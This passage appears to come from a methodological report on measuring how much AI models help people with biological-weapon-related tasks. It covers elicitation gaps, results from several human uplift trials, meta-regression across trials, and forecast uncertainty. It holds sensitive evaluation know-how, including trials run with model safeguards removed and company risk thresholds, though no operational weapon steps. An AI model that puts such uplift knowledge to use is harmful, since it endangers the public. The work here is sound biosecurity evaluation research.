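Even on a task of the right difficulty, a trial's results depend on both how capable the model is and how well participants use it. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), warns that trials may therefore understate what a model can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to get the most from it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do when someone uses it well and what trial participants get from it. This gap appeared among Merali's professionals in 2025, when their grades stayed flat while the models' own grades rose.

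### How the gap changes a curve

In this invented trial, participants get half of what a skilled user could get from each model. The last column shows the results for more practised users, who would get 70%. The last row is for a model that nobody has built yet.

| Capability score | Success rate in skilled hands | Trial participants (half) | More practised users (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 30% | 15% | 21% |
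| 150 | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 160 | 70% | 35% | 49% |
| 170 (future) | 90% | 45% | 63% |

A line fitted to the trial's results predicts a success rate of 45% with the next model. But people will have had more practice with AI by the time that model comes out. If they have reached the 70% level, the forecast is 18 percentage points too low, even if it was exactly right about what the model can do.

The projection can also be too high, because a stronger model may give answers that novices can't judge or don't bother to read. If users got only 40% of what the next model could do, their success rate would be 36%, hardly better than with the previous model.

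The size of the gap depends on the model as well as the user. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put 19 models into small teams and scored each one only on tasks it could solve alone. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates.

In one kind of test, a model must get a crucial fact from a teammate who doesn't realise it matters. A novice asking a chatbot for help is often in the teammate's position. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while open-weight models passed 30%. The teammates were other AI models or followed a script, so the figures may not apply to people. If they do, a trial that uses open-weight models for low doses and closed models for high doses will produce too steep a curve, because the closed models are also better at asking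 for what they need to know.

### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

The online biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measured the gap most directly, because the models also attempted the tasks alone. Its 57 participants were all biology novices. The ten without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions from six of the eight sets of tasks. The 47 with science or engineering backgrounds worked on the other two sets, which involved coding, and typically did one task each. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

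Novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as novices with only the internet, which is a large uplift. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline result says "4.16 times as accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and Cochrane warns against reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. With a control rate of 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to accuracy between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high.

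People with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. These are the scores that Zhang and colleagues give as numbers for five of the six question sets:

| Task set | Internet only | With AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology techniques | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
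| Practical research skills | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

The exception was a long virology design task, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were less useful because nobody had to search for the information.

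Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. This result is less impressive because the novices had up to 90 minutes for most questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each. Since only the novices had AI, the trial also doesn't show that AI closes the gap between novices and experts when both have it.

The question sets also depend on only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, and this could have exaggerated the uplift. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If the ten novices reacted the same way, their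 scores without AI were lower than they would have been in a separate control arm.

People with AI scored about half as much as the models did alone on molecular biology techniques, and about 70% as much on practical research skills. Ignoring good answers doesn't fully explain this elicitation gap, since about 83% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But a novice who sees two models disagree often can't tell which is right. Even when people with AI were completely confident in an answer, their accuracy averaged only about 45%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

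Participants beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that interacting with a model helps most on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, which could instead explain the result and led the researchers to stop collecting data on that set early.

Refusals seem to have done little to widen the gap. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But that figure comes from an AI model's analysis of the participants' notes, and people may not have written down every difficulty. The analysis also looks noisy, because it flagged refusals for 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who had no model to refuse them.

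Zhang and colleagues report how much people used each model (Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the most messages, at 33.5%) but not how well people did with each one, so their results don't give a dose-response curve. Even a breakdown of results by model would be hard to interpret, because participants chose their own models.

### How novices used AI in the laboratory

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to an arm. The training covered prompting in general, with no examples from the trial's tasks. People in the AI arm then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the total length of each person's conversations over the eight weeks ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens.

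Some participants apparently didn't use features that could have helped them. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model work out what had gone wrong with an experiment. The true share may be lower, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The records from Claude didn't include files, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would count as never having sent one.

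It isn't clear that more images would have helped. Uploading more images didn't predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), and neither did heavier use in general, perhaps because people who were stuck sent more.

Participants in the AI arm lost confidence in the models between the second week and the eighth, while those in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. These opinions are equally consistent with the models giving poor advice and with participants not knowing how to get good advice. Hong and colleagues consider both explanations possible and can't say how much each contributed.

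### Where the advice went wrong

The conversations are better evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to select the right materials from a list and choose a suitable method. This part required only data analysis, where a language model should be most useful.

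The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt instead:

| Stage | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
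| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The new count includes only the 29 people who had a workable plan, so the same 12 successes give a rate of 41%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work, in which case 41% is too high for everyone else.

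About half of the people in the AI arm who requested materials failed before their manual skill could make a difference. The counts cover only that arm, so they don't show whether people without AI planned any better.

Rodriguez and colleagues blame much of this on the models' mistakes, several of which 2026 models no longer make. Newer models also handle badly written prompts better, which matters when choosing a capability scale. Benchmarks mostly consist of carefully worded questions, so they don't measure this improvement, and novices' results could improve faster than benchmark scores suggest.

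### Replaying old prompts on new models

A new trial takes months, but researchers can send the prompts from an old trial to a new model in an afternoon. Experts then score the new advice, or researchers grade it against an answer key. This gives a quick estimate of what would have happened at a higher dose, and it can cover far more models than a trial with people could.

Queen and Zou (2026) did something similar with published research in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, then fitted trend lines. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Many of the effects that disappeared were capability failures, such as making up references. Those that persisted mostly involved preferences and judgment. This suggests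 that a replay is good at detecting whether a factual mistake has gone away, and that it should be routine before anyone relies on a trial more than a year old.

But people also have to follow better advice and carry it out successfully. In the DNA assembly task, suppose that replayed prompts show a new model recommending a workable plan to 54 of the 60 people who requested materials. If all 54 had followed the advice and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 22 successes, or 29% of the AI arm. If only three quarters had followed it, the same success rate would have produced about 17 successes, or 22%. The control arm's success rate was 18%, so the estimated uplift would be 10 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. Replaying prompts can't show which estimate is right, because it doesn't show whether people would have followed the advice.

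A more basic problem with replaying old transcripts is that a real user would have reacted to the better answer. For example, a participant might get a bad plan from an old model and spend the next 20 messages trying to find out why it failed. A new model might have got the plan right at once, making those messages unnecessary. Replaying them tests how well the new model helps people recover from mistakes it wouldn't have made. It also misses the benefit of a model asking for a photograph or a missing detail, since the old transcript contains no reply.

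The cleanest replay uses only the first message of each conversation, or stops where the old and new answers first differ in a way that matters. Researchers could also have a fresh volunteer continue the conversation with the new model from that point. Using another AI model to play the novice would be cheaper, but it might write clearer questions and notice more errors than a real novice would.

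Before trusting any of these methods, researchers should try them on models already tested in trials with people. If replayed prompts can't reproduce the difference that an existing trial found between two models, researchers have little reason to trust the results for a third model.

### Is hands-on skill a barrier?

People often argue that written advice can't teach laboratory work, because much of the skill is tacit, meaning hard to put into words. If this is right, a dose-response curve for biology should level off once the models' advice is good enough, and further gains will depend on people's hands-on skill.

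*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, for SecureBio, 2026) rejects the need for tacit knowledge as a source of reassurance. It argues that the term covers very different things. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which large numbers of people already have. It cites the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the thousands of students, including high-schoolers, who enter an annual biology engineering competition.

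Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) prominently argues the opposing view, that specialised expertise and the organisation needed to use it are serious obstacles. Hong and colleagues lean partly towards this view, suggesting that people may learn some skills better from demonstrations than from text.

Jia and colleagues' examples are weaker than they look, because students usually have teachers, working equipment and a course that someone else designed. A novice working alone may have none of these. The Active Site trial is closer to that situation. More than half of the control arm learned to grow cells, which people had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill. Yet few people in either arm completed the whole core sequence after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The reanalysis of the transcripts found that bad planning caused many of the failures in DNA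 assembly, which weakens the case for a hands-on barrier, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

A trial could test this directly by giving one arm an expert's correct written instructions for the same harmless task. If 40% of that arm succeeded, the curve for text advice would probably level off near 40%. It could go a little higher because a chatbot, unlike written instructions, can respond when something goes wrong. Running the trial for longer would show whether the remaining failures came from a lasting lack of skill or too little practice.

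### Determined attackers and casual ones

Volunteers in a trial differ from both determined and casual attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* to argue that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Most trial participants aren't motivated in that sense. Active Site's participants worked four hours a day and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker has no such limits and could spend months learning to use the models. Righetti points out that, long after a model's release, other people may also build software that makes it more useful.

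In other ways, the trial made the volunteers' work easier. Active Site provided the laboratory, the equipment and a list of materials, and divided the work into separate tasks with clear goals. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the trial, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone acting on a whim would have to obtain everything alone, would meet more refusals, and would probably give up much sooner, so the trial probably overstates that person's chance of success.

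Most of these conditions affect the control arm too, so one that raises or lowers success rates doesn't necessarily do the same to the uplift. More time would help people with only a search engine as well as people with AI. Providing the laboratory raises success rates in both arms, but it also removes any help AI might have given with setting one up. A trial could get the success rates wrong for real attackers and still get the uplift roughly right, or the reverse.

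### Measuring the gap

The best remedy is to add arms that support the user to different degrees. Here are invented results for one model and one task:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novice with the internet only | 10% |
| Novice with the model | 25% |
| Novice with the model and a week of training | 32% |
| Novice with the model and expert-written prompts | 45% |
| Expert user with the model | 60% |

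The ordinary comparison gives an uplift of 15 percentage points. Training adds 7 more and expert-written prompts add 20, so in this example people's main problem is knowing what to ask. If the prompts had added nothing, the problem would more likely have been judging the answers or acting on them.

**Training** is the simplest of these to vary. Hong and colleagues suggest more intensive and more frequent training in future trials. Randomly assigning different amounts of training would also let researchers estimate how much the curve might rise as the public gains experience. The training should be equally relevant to every model in the trial, or it will favour whichever model the instructors know best.

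A model-only arm, in which the model works alone, costs little for computer tasks and shows when people are making the model's work worse. For laboratory tasks, an experienced technician could follow the model's instructions exactly, which would separate the quality of the advice from the novice's manual skill. But a model working alone can score below what it can achieve with a person's help. In *Beyond Automation*, most of the people using the model reached an internal network that it never reached by itself.

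**Expert-written prompts** help to show more of what a model can do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next in 20 cases. The best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint and a novice usually can't, so testing the model alone may miss ability that a skilled user would bring out. Researchers can write these prompts once and reuse them with every model. For dangerous subjects, they should keep the prompts private, since a good set would itself give uplift.

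Agents and tools are best treated as a second factor alongside the dose. Researchers randomly assign each participant both a model and a way of using it, such as a plain chat window or an agent that can run commands. Suppose that switching from an old model to a new one raises the success rate from 20% to 25% in the chat window, but from 25% to 50% with an agent. A trial that tested only the chat window would find an almost flat curve, and a projection from it would miss most of the new model's effect when used as an agent.

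Testing every model under all of these conditions would be far too expensive. A cheaper design gives novices the ordinary version of each model, and adds the full set of supports (training, expert prompts and an agent) for only the weakest and strongest models. This produces a curve for ordinary users and a rough line for well-supported ones. If the gap between them is wider for the strongest model, the curve for ordinary users increasingly understates what the models can do, and a company that worries about determined attackers should base its projection on the line for well-supported users.

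## Building a curve from separate trials of successive models

A dose-response trial with enough models and participants would cost millions of dollars. It would be much cheaper to collect the trials that companies and researchers have already run, each on the models available at the time, and treat every model as a point on one curve. Biology is the obvious place to try this, because Anthropic alone has tested at least eight models with human participants since 2024.

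### The trials so far

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon team's paper from July 2026, compares 11 studies, including its own. RAND ran one of the earliest randomized studies. It gave 15 teams either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and compared the biological attack plans they wrote. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students.

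Two very small trials took place in laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices, five with AI and five without, tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The results tended to favour the AI group, but with groups this small, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant (p = 0.21). Anthropic's laboratory trial had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift.

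These are the main trials apart from the larger ones by Active Site and by Scale AI and SecureBio:

| Trial | AI model | Participants | Control arm | What was scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Unnamed, from summer 2023 | 15 teams | Internet | Attack plan | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy and completeness of answers | Mild uplift at most, not significant |
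| Anthropic, 2024 | Two versions of Claude 3 | 30 experts | No model | Tasks related to misuse | No significant uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | One model | 10 novices | No AI | Laboratory work, pass or fail | Leaned towards AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 8–10 novices per group | Internet | Acquisition plan | 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 21 PhD-level biologists | Internet | Laboratory protocol | 1.97 times the control score |
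| Anthropic, 2026 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet | Laboratory protocol | 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures |
| Amazon, 2026 | Unreleased model | 139 non-experts (biology only) | Internet | Attack plan | No material uplift |

The early trials were too small to show that uplift was zero, even though the last column seems to show it staying at zero through 2024 and rising sharply in 2025. Fewer refusals could also explain part of the rise, because RAND's teams used models with their ordinary safeguards, while Anthropic removed the safeguards for its 2025 trials.

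### Anthropic's two series

Anthropic's results come closest to a usable series, but they belong to two different trials that are easy to confuse.

In one trial, novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. An earlier group with Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated grading scheme. All the plans contained critical failures.

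Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times, below the upper threshold. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards.

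The other trial gave PhD-level biologists a harder and narrower job, writing a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic reports the scores of the groups with AI and the uplift ratios, and dividing one by the other gives the approximate control scores:

| Model | Score with AI | Uplift ratio | Control score (calculated) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 1.32 | 31% | 10 |
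| Opus 4 | 50% | 1.82 | 27% | 22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 67% | 1.97 | 34% | 33 |

Opus 4 therefore has two uplift ratios, 2.53 for novices writing a plan and 1.82 for biologists writing a protocol. A reader who compared the headline figures in each model's system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) would see a drop from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and conclude that the newer model helped people less.

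The third round of the protocol trial, in 2026, is harder to add to the table because Anthropic gives the average scores only in a chart, which people have read differently. One reading is 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary, puts the control group at 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. A ratio of 1.7 would mean that uplift fell after Opus 4.5, while 2.4 would mean that it rose.

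The number of critical failures is clearer. Each protocol had 18 points where a failure would ruin the whole procedure. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. Mythos Preview averaged below 4.5, but by then Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8. It had called the original thresholds highly conservative and said it might revise them, so the change may be reasonable. But because the threshold moved, a series of pass-or-fail verdicts would show no change between the two models, while the original threshold would have shown one.

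### Regression across trials

Medical researchers often combine separate trials with meta-regression, which fits a line through the trials' results as if each trial were a single observation. For a trial of a model with capability C, the equation is

uplift = a + b × C + t + sampling error

Here t is the amount by which the trial's own conditions, such as its task and graders, push the result above or below the line. If s is the trial's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of t, the trial gets a weight of

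1 / (s² + τ²)

Suppose a large trial has a standard error of 5 points and a small one has a standard error of 15. If conditions made no difference (τ = 0), the large trial would count nine times as much as the small one. If τ is 10 points, it counts only 2.6 times as much, because recruiting more people doesn't make a trial's task or graders more typical.

The weights for Anthropic's trials are also uncertain. The Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13 and the control group 25% ± 13, but 13 could be either the standard deviation among about nine participants per group or the standard error of each average. The 38-point gain has a standard error of 6 points in the first case and 18 in the second. With τ at zero, the trial would get nine times as much weight in the first case.

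Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also shared a control group of eight to ten people. If that group happened to be unusually weak, both models' uplift estimates are too high, so the regression shouldn't treat them as two independent results.

A bigger problem is that t must be unrelated to capability, and in this series it isn't. As its models improved, Anthropic changed the participants from novices to biologists with PhDs, the task from a general plan to a specialised protocol, and the time limit from two days to four and then three. The slope therefore combines the effect of better models with the effects of these changes. With only about half a dozen results, a regression can't adjust separately for the participants, task, time limit and graders.

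The dose is uncertain too. Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. If researchers use the released model's benchmark score as the dose, they will probably plot that result too far to the right.

### How a ratio can fall while models improve

The Opus 4.5 trial shows how much the control group's score affects the measured uplift. Its participants had four days instead of the two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control score rose from about 27% to 34%. If it had stayed at 27% and the AI group had still scored 67%, the uplift would have been 2.4 times instead of 1.97, well above the 2 times that Anthropic had registered as a warning sign. But this isn't a fair correction, since the extra days probably helped the AI group too.

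In an invented example, the effect is large enough to reverse the trend:

| | Control arm | AI arm | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, model A | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 points |
| Second trial, model B | 40% | 80% | 2.0 | 40 points |
| Second trial, model A again | 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 25 points |

An evaluator with only the first two rows could reach three different conclusions, because the ratio fell, the difference rose by 10 points, and the score of the people with AI rose by 30. In the last row, which has both models under the same conditions, people scored 15 points higher with B than with A. The other 15 points of the 30-point rise came from the second trial being easier for people with AI.

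Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline would solve the problem of control groups improving over time, but researchers can't recreate this one because they can't undo the practice volunteers have since gained with chatbots.

### Making separate trials comparable

Model A in the last row is an anchor, an older model that researchers test again in a new trial to measure how much the conditions have changed. The Mythos Preview trial tested Opus 4.6 alongside Mythos Preview, so those two are directly comparable. The Opus 4.6 group made more critical errors (6.6) than the Opus 4.5 group had in the previous trial (5.6). Because the new trial didn't retest Opus 4.5, nobody can tell whether Opus 4.6 was worse, the trial was harder, or the difference was due to chance in a group of ten people.

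Keeping one anchor for years is better than retesting only the previous model each time. Suppose a comparison of two models within a trial has a standard error of 6 points. If four trials link five models in a chain, each comparing one model with the next, the comparison between the first and last has a standard error of 12 points (6 × √4). If every trial includes the same anchor, the standard error is about 8.5 points (6 × √2), however many trials come between them.

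An anchor, such as Grok 4 in the persuasion trials, works only if the changed conditions affect every model equally. They may not, since extra time might help someone more if they have a better model. The anchor also has to remain available and good enough to help with the task, so evaluators should include both the old and new anchors in at least one trial before retiring the old one.

**Regrading old answers** is cheaper because it needs no new participants. Researchers keep the plans or protocols from every trial, mix them with the new ones, and have the same experts grade them all without knowing when or how anyone wrote them. This removes differences between graders and grading schemes. For example, Deloitte's updated score for Sonnet 3.7 put the three models in the planning trial on the same scale.

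Regrading the control groups' answers would also show how much people without AI had improved. It can't show why they improved, so it works best with an anchor. The answers need some editing first, because a mention of a recent website or an AI model would reveal when they were written. Before the experts saw the plans in Amazon's trial, staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model. An archive of the best attack plans would be dangerous, so it needs strong security.

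Both methods depend on a shared task. Companies already share a test of virology knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so sharing a task for human trials seems feasible. They would need to keep the task's details secret and add a harder task before participants started getting full marks.

### Amazon's proposal for common components

The Amazon team addresses part of this problem with its Threshold Exceedance Criteria. These divide an uplift trial into three components that researchers should define in advance: who can take part, which kind of attack the trial covers, and how much improvement counts.

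The criteria set a minimum and a maximum background for participants. In biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a relevant degree. The attacks must be intended to cause at least 100 casualties, and the trial must cover several stages, from getting materials to using the weapon. Besides material uplift, the criteria cover whether the model teaches at an expert's level and gives practical instructions, and whether the finished plans are likely enough to work.

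Definitions like these would have made the differences between Anthropic's two trials obvious. The paper's separate results for new and revised plans are also useful because, in at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions. Putting them on one curve would be a mistake.

But agreeing on components doesn't put scores on a common scale. Two teams that follow the same definitions but use different scenarios and graders could get scores 20 points apart for the same model. The Amazon team also expects to recalibrate its scoring, thresholds and scenarios as models improve. That is sensible for judging each new model, but after each recalibration, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless researchers also regrade old answers or retest an old model.

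Some of the criteria are unsuitable for a curve anyway. The team counted teaching as expert-level if experts rated at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans that highly, and the model passed in all four domains, with 19% to 69% of plans getting that rating. The test for whether plans would work uses a different threshold in each domain, based on how often past plots got as far as using a weapon. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, which passed that domain's threshold of 7% but would have failed biology's threshold of 26%.

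The team then trained the model to be safer, and in a retest it no longer exceeded the thresholds. In a series that included both versions, uplift would fall with no loss of general capability.

### Whether companies still run human trials

A series also needs trials of new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, listed one human uplift trial at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It apparently covered only recent models, since it left out OpenAI's 2024 trial.

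OpenAI rated the biological and chemical capability of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life sciences research, as "High" but below "Critical". A category like this can't serve as a point on a curve, whatever tests it is based on, because two models rated "High" could differ greatly in how much they help people.

Anthropic still tests its models with people, but it has moved away from trials that could extend its series. Its June 2026 evaluations of Mythos 5 didn't include the virus protocol trial. Instead, five teams of three designed catastrophic scenarios, and six PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in using language models on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Anthropic reports that the crop teams took 16 hours and graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

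That is about a 36-fold speed-up, assuming an eight-hour working day, but it is relative to the graders' guess rather than a control group. Such guesses can be far off, as they were in the Active Site trial.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a similar crop exercise and a round of expert ratings but reports no results from a control group. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, the same median experts had given Mythos Preview. A scale this coarse could easily miss real progress between the two models.

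Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves money where a trial is unlikely to change a decision. But trials of those models would fill in the middle of a curve, or show how much models of similar capability differ.

### Experts may become dangerous first

Most of the trials with results for novices test whether AI can make an amateur dangerous. One objection is that experts will benefit first, because they ask better questions, notice mistakes and already know how to work in a laboratory. If so, a series of trials that includes only novices will give a late warning.

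Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. The trial used both ordinary GPT-4 and a research version with fewer refusals, so unequal access to the two could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more useful for chemistry to users with more expertise. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their work.

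Other evidence suggests the opposite. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice its errors outside their field. In the Mythos 5 crop exercise, two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

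With six teams, that is weak evidence. If specialist knowledge made no difference, general biologists would take the top two places 20% of the time. A modest advantage for specialists could also easily go unnoticed. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead. The general biologists also had PhDs, so neither exercise shows what a novice could do.

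Part of the debate comes from confusing how much people's scores improve with how high they end up. Suppose a plan has to score 60 to be workable, and AI raises experts from 50 to 65 and novices from 10 to 45. Novices gain more than twice as many points, and their score is multiplied by 4.5 against 1.3 for experts, but only the experts now have a workable plan. A series of trials with only novices would therefore give a late warning, even though novices gain more.

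The Amazon team leaves experts out, partly because it thinks their existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. In a randomized trial it shouldn't, because the control group has the same ability. If anything, experts would show less uplift because they have less room to improve. The team's other reason is better. It argues that experts could already plan an attack, and safety frameworks are mostly meant to identify whether a model creates new threats. But this argument treats all experts alike. A biologist who has never worked with dangerous viruses may be able to do much more with a model's help, and there are far more biologists like that than specialists.

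Anthropic's protocol trials cover this middle group, but only through written work. The Active Site and Los Alamos laboratory trials both used novices. A series meant to give early warning also needs to test trained biologists in the laboratory, and to report each group's success against a fixed standard as well as its uplift.

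## Projecting uplift for models that do not exist yet

Evaluators project from a curve in the same way whether its points come from one trial or several. They forecast the next model's score on the capability scale, read the uplift off the curve at that score, and estimate how far off the projection could be.

In the invented trial, the models score 130, 140, 150 and 160, and the fitted line rises from a 20% success rate with the weakest model to 50% with the strongest. If the next model scores 175, extending the line gives a predicted success rate of 65%.

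The 175 is itself a forecast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances 0.45 to 0.67 units a year on their scale, so three more years could add 1.35 to 2 units. That range allows for errors in measuring the old trend, but not for a change of pace. When they extended the trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as the hardest test, but Epoch AI's newer trend line was too low again in 2026. A company can probably forecast its own next model better because it knows its plans, although OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster than the older trend would have predicted.

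### How the error grows

For a straight line fitted to K models, the uncertainty at a dose x is

variance of the line at x = s² × [1/K + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²]

Here xₖ is the dose of each tested model, x̄ is the average dose, and s is the standard deviation of the models' results around the line. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty in the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty in its slope and grows with the square of the distance from the average dose.

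If we rescale the four models' scores so that 130 becomes −1 and 160 becomes 1, the sum in the formula is 2.22. The brackets contain 0.25 at the centre and 0.25 + 4/2.22 = 2.05 at 2, which is a score of 175. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.9 times as large at 175 as at the centre.

That is only the uncertainty in the line. A new model's result will also lie above or below the line, which adds another s² to the variance. The next table gives 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the result of a future trial of one new model. It assumes 88 people per model and true differences of 5 points between models, as in the earlier calculation of trial size. These assumptions make s about 7 points.

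| Score of the new model | Standard error of the line, relative to the centre | Interval with 4 tested models | Interval with 8 tested models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (centre) | 1.0 | ±34 points | ±18 points |
| 160 (strongest tested) | 1.7 | ±40 points | ±20 points |
| 175 | 2.9 | ±53 points | ±25 points |
| 190 | 4.1 | ±70 points | ±31 points |

With four models, the forecast of 65% for the next model could be wrong by 53 points in either direction, which makes it useless. With eight models, the forecast range is 40% to 90%. If the forecast extended as far beyond the tested models as Merali's productivity projection did, the standard error of the line fitted to four models would be about eight times what it is at the centre of the tested range.

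Uncertainty about the new model's score matters less in this example. If the forecast of 175 has a standard deviation of 4 points, the eight-model interval widens from ±25 to about ±27.

Monte Carlo simulation is the easiest way to combine all of these errors, especially when the curve isn't straight. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate risks from AI. For an uplift projection, a program would draw a possible score for the next model, a possible curve, and a possible distance between the model and that curve. It would repeat this thousands of times and report the spread of the results. The program has to draw each curve's height and slope together, because a curve that is too steep also tends to be too low for weak models.

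### Three curves through the same points

The intervals above assume that the true curve is a straight line. If it isn't, they are too narrow, often by more than all the other errors combined.

Suppose a trial finds success rates of 6%, 8%, 11% and 15% at four equally spaced doses. Here are three curves fitted to those results. The last is a logistic curve that levels off at 20%, as it might if four in five people lacked the manual skill to finish the task, whatever advice they got.

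| Dose | Trial result | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 8% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 14.5% |
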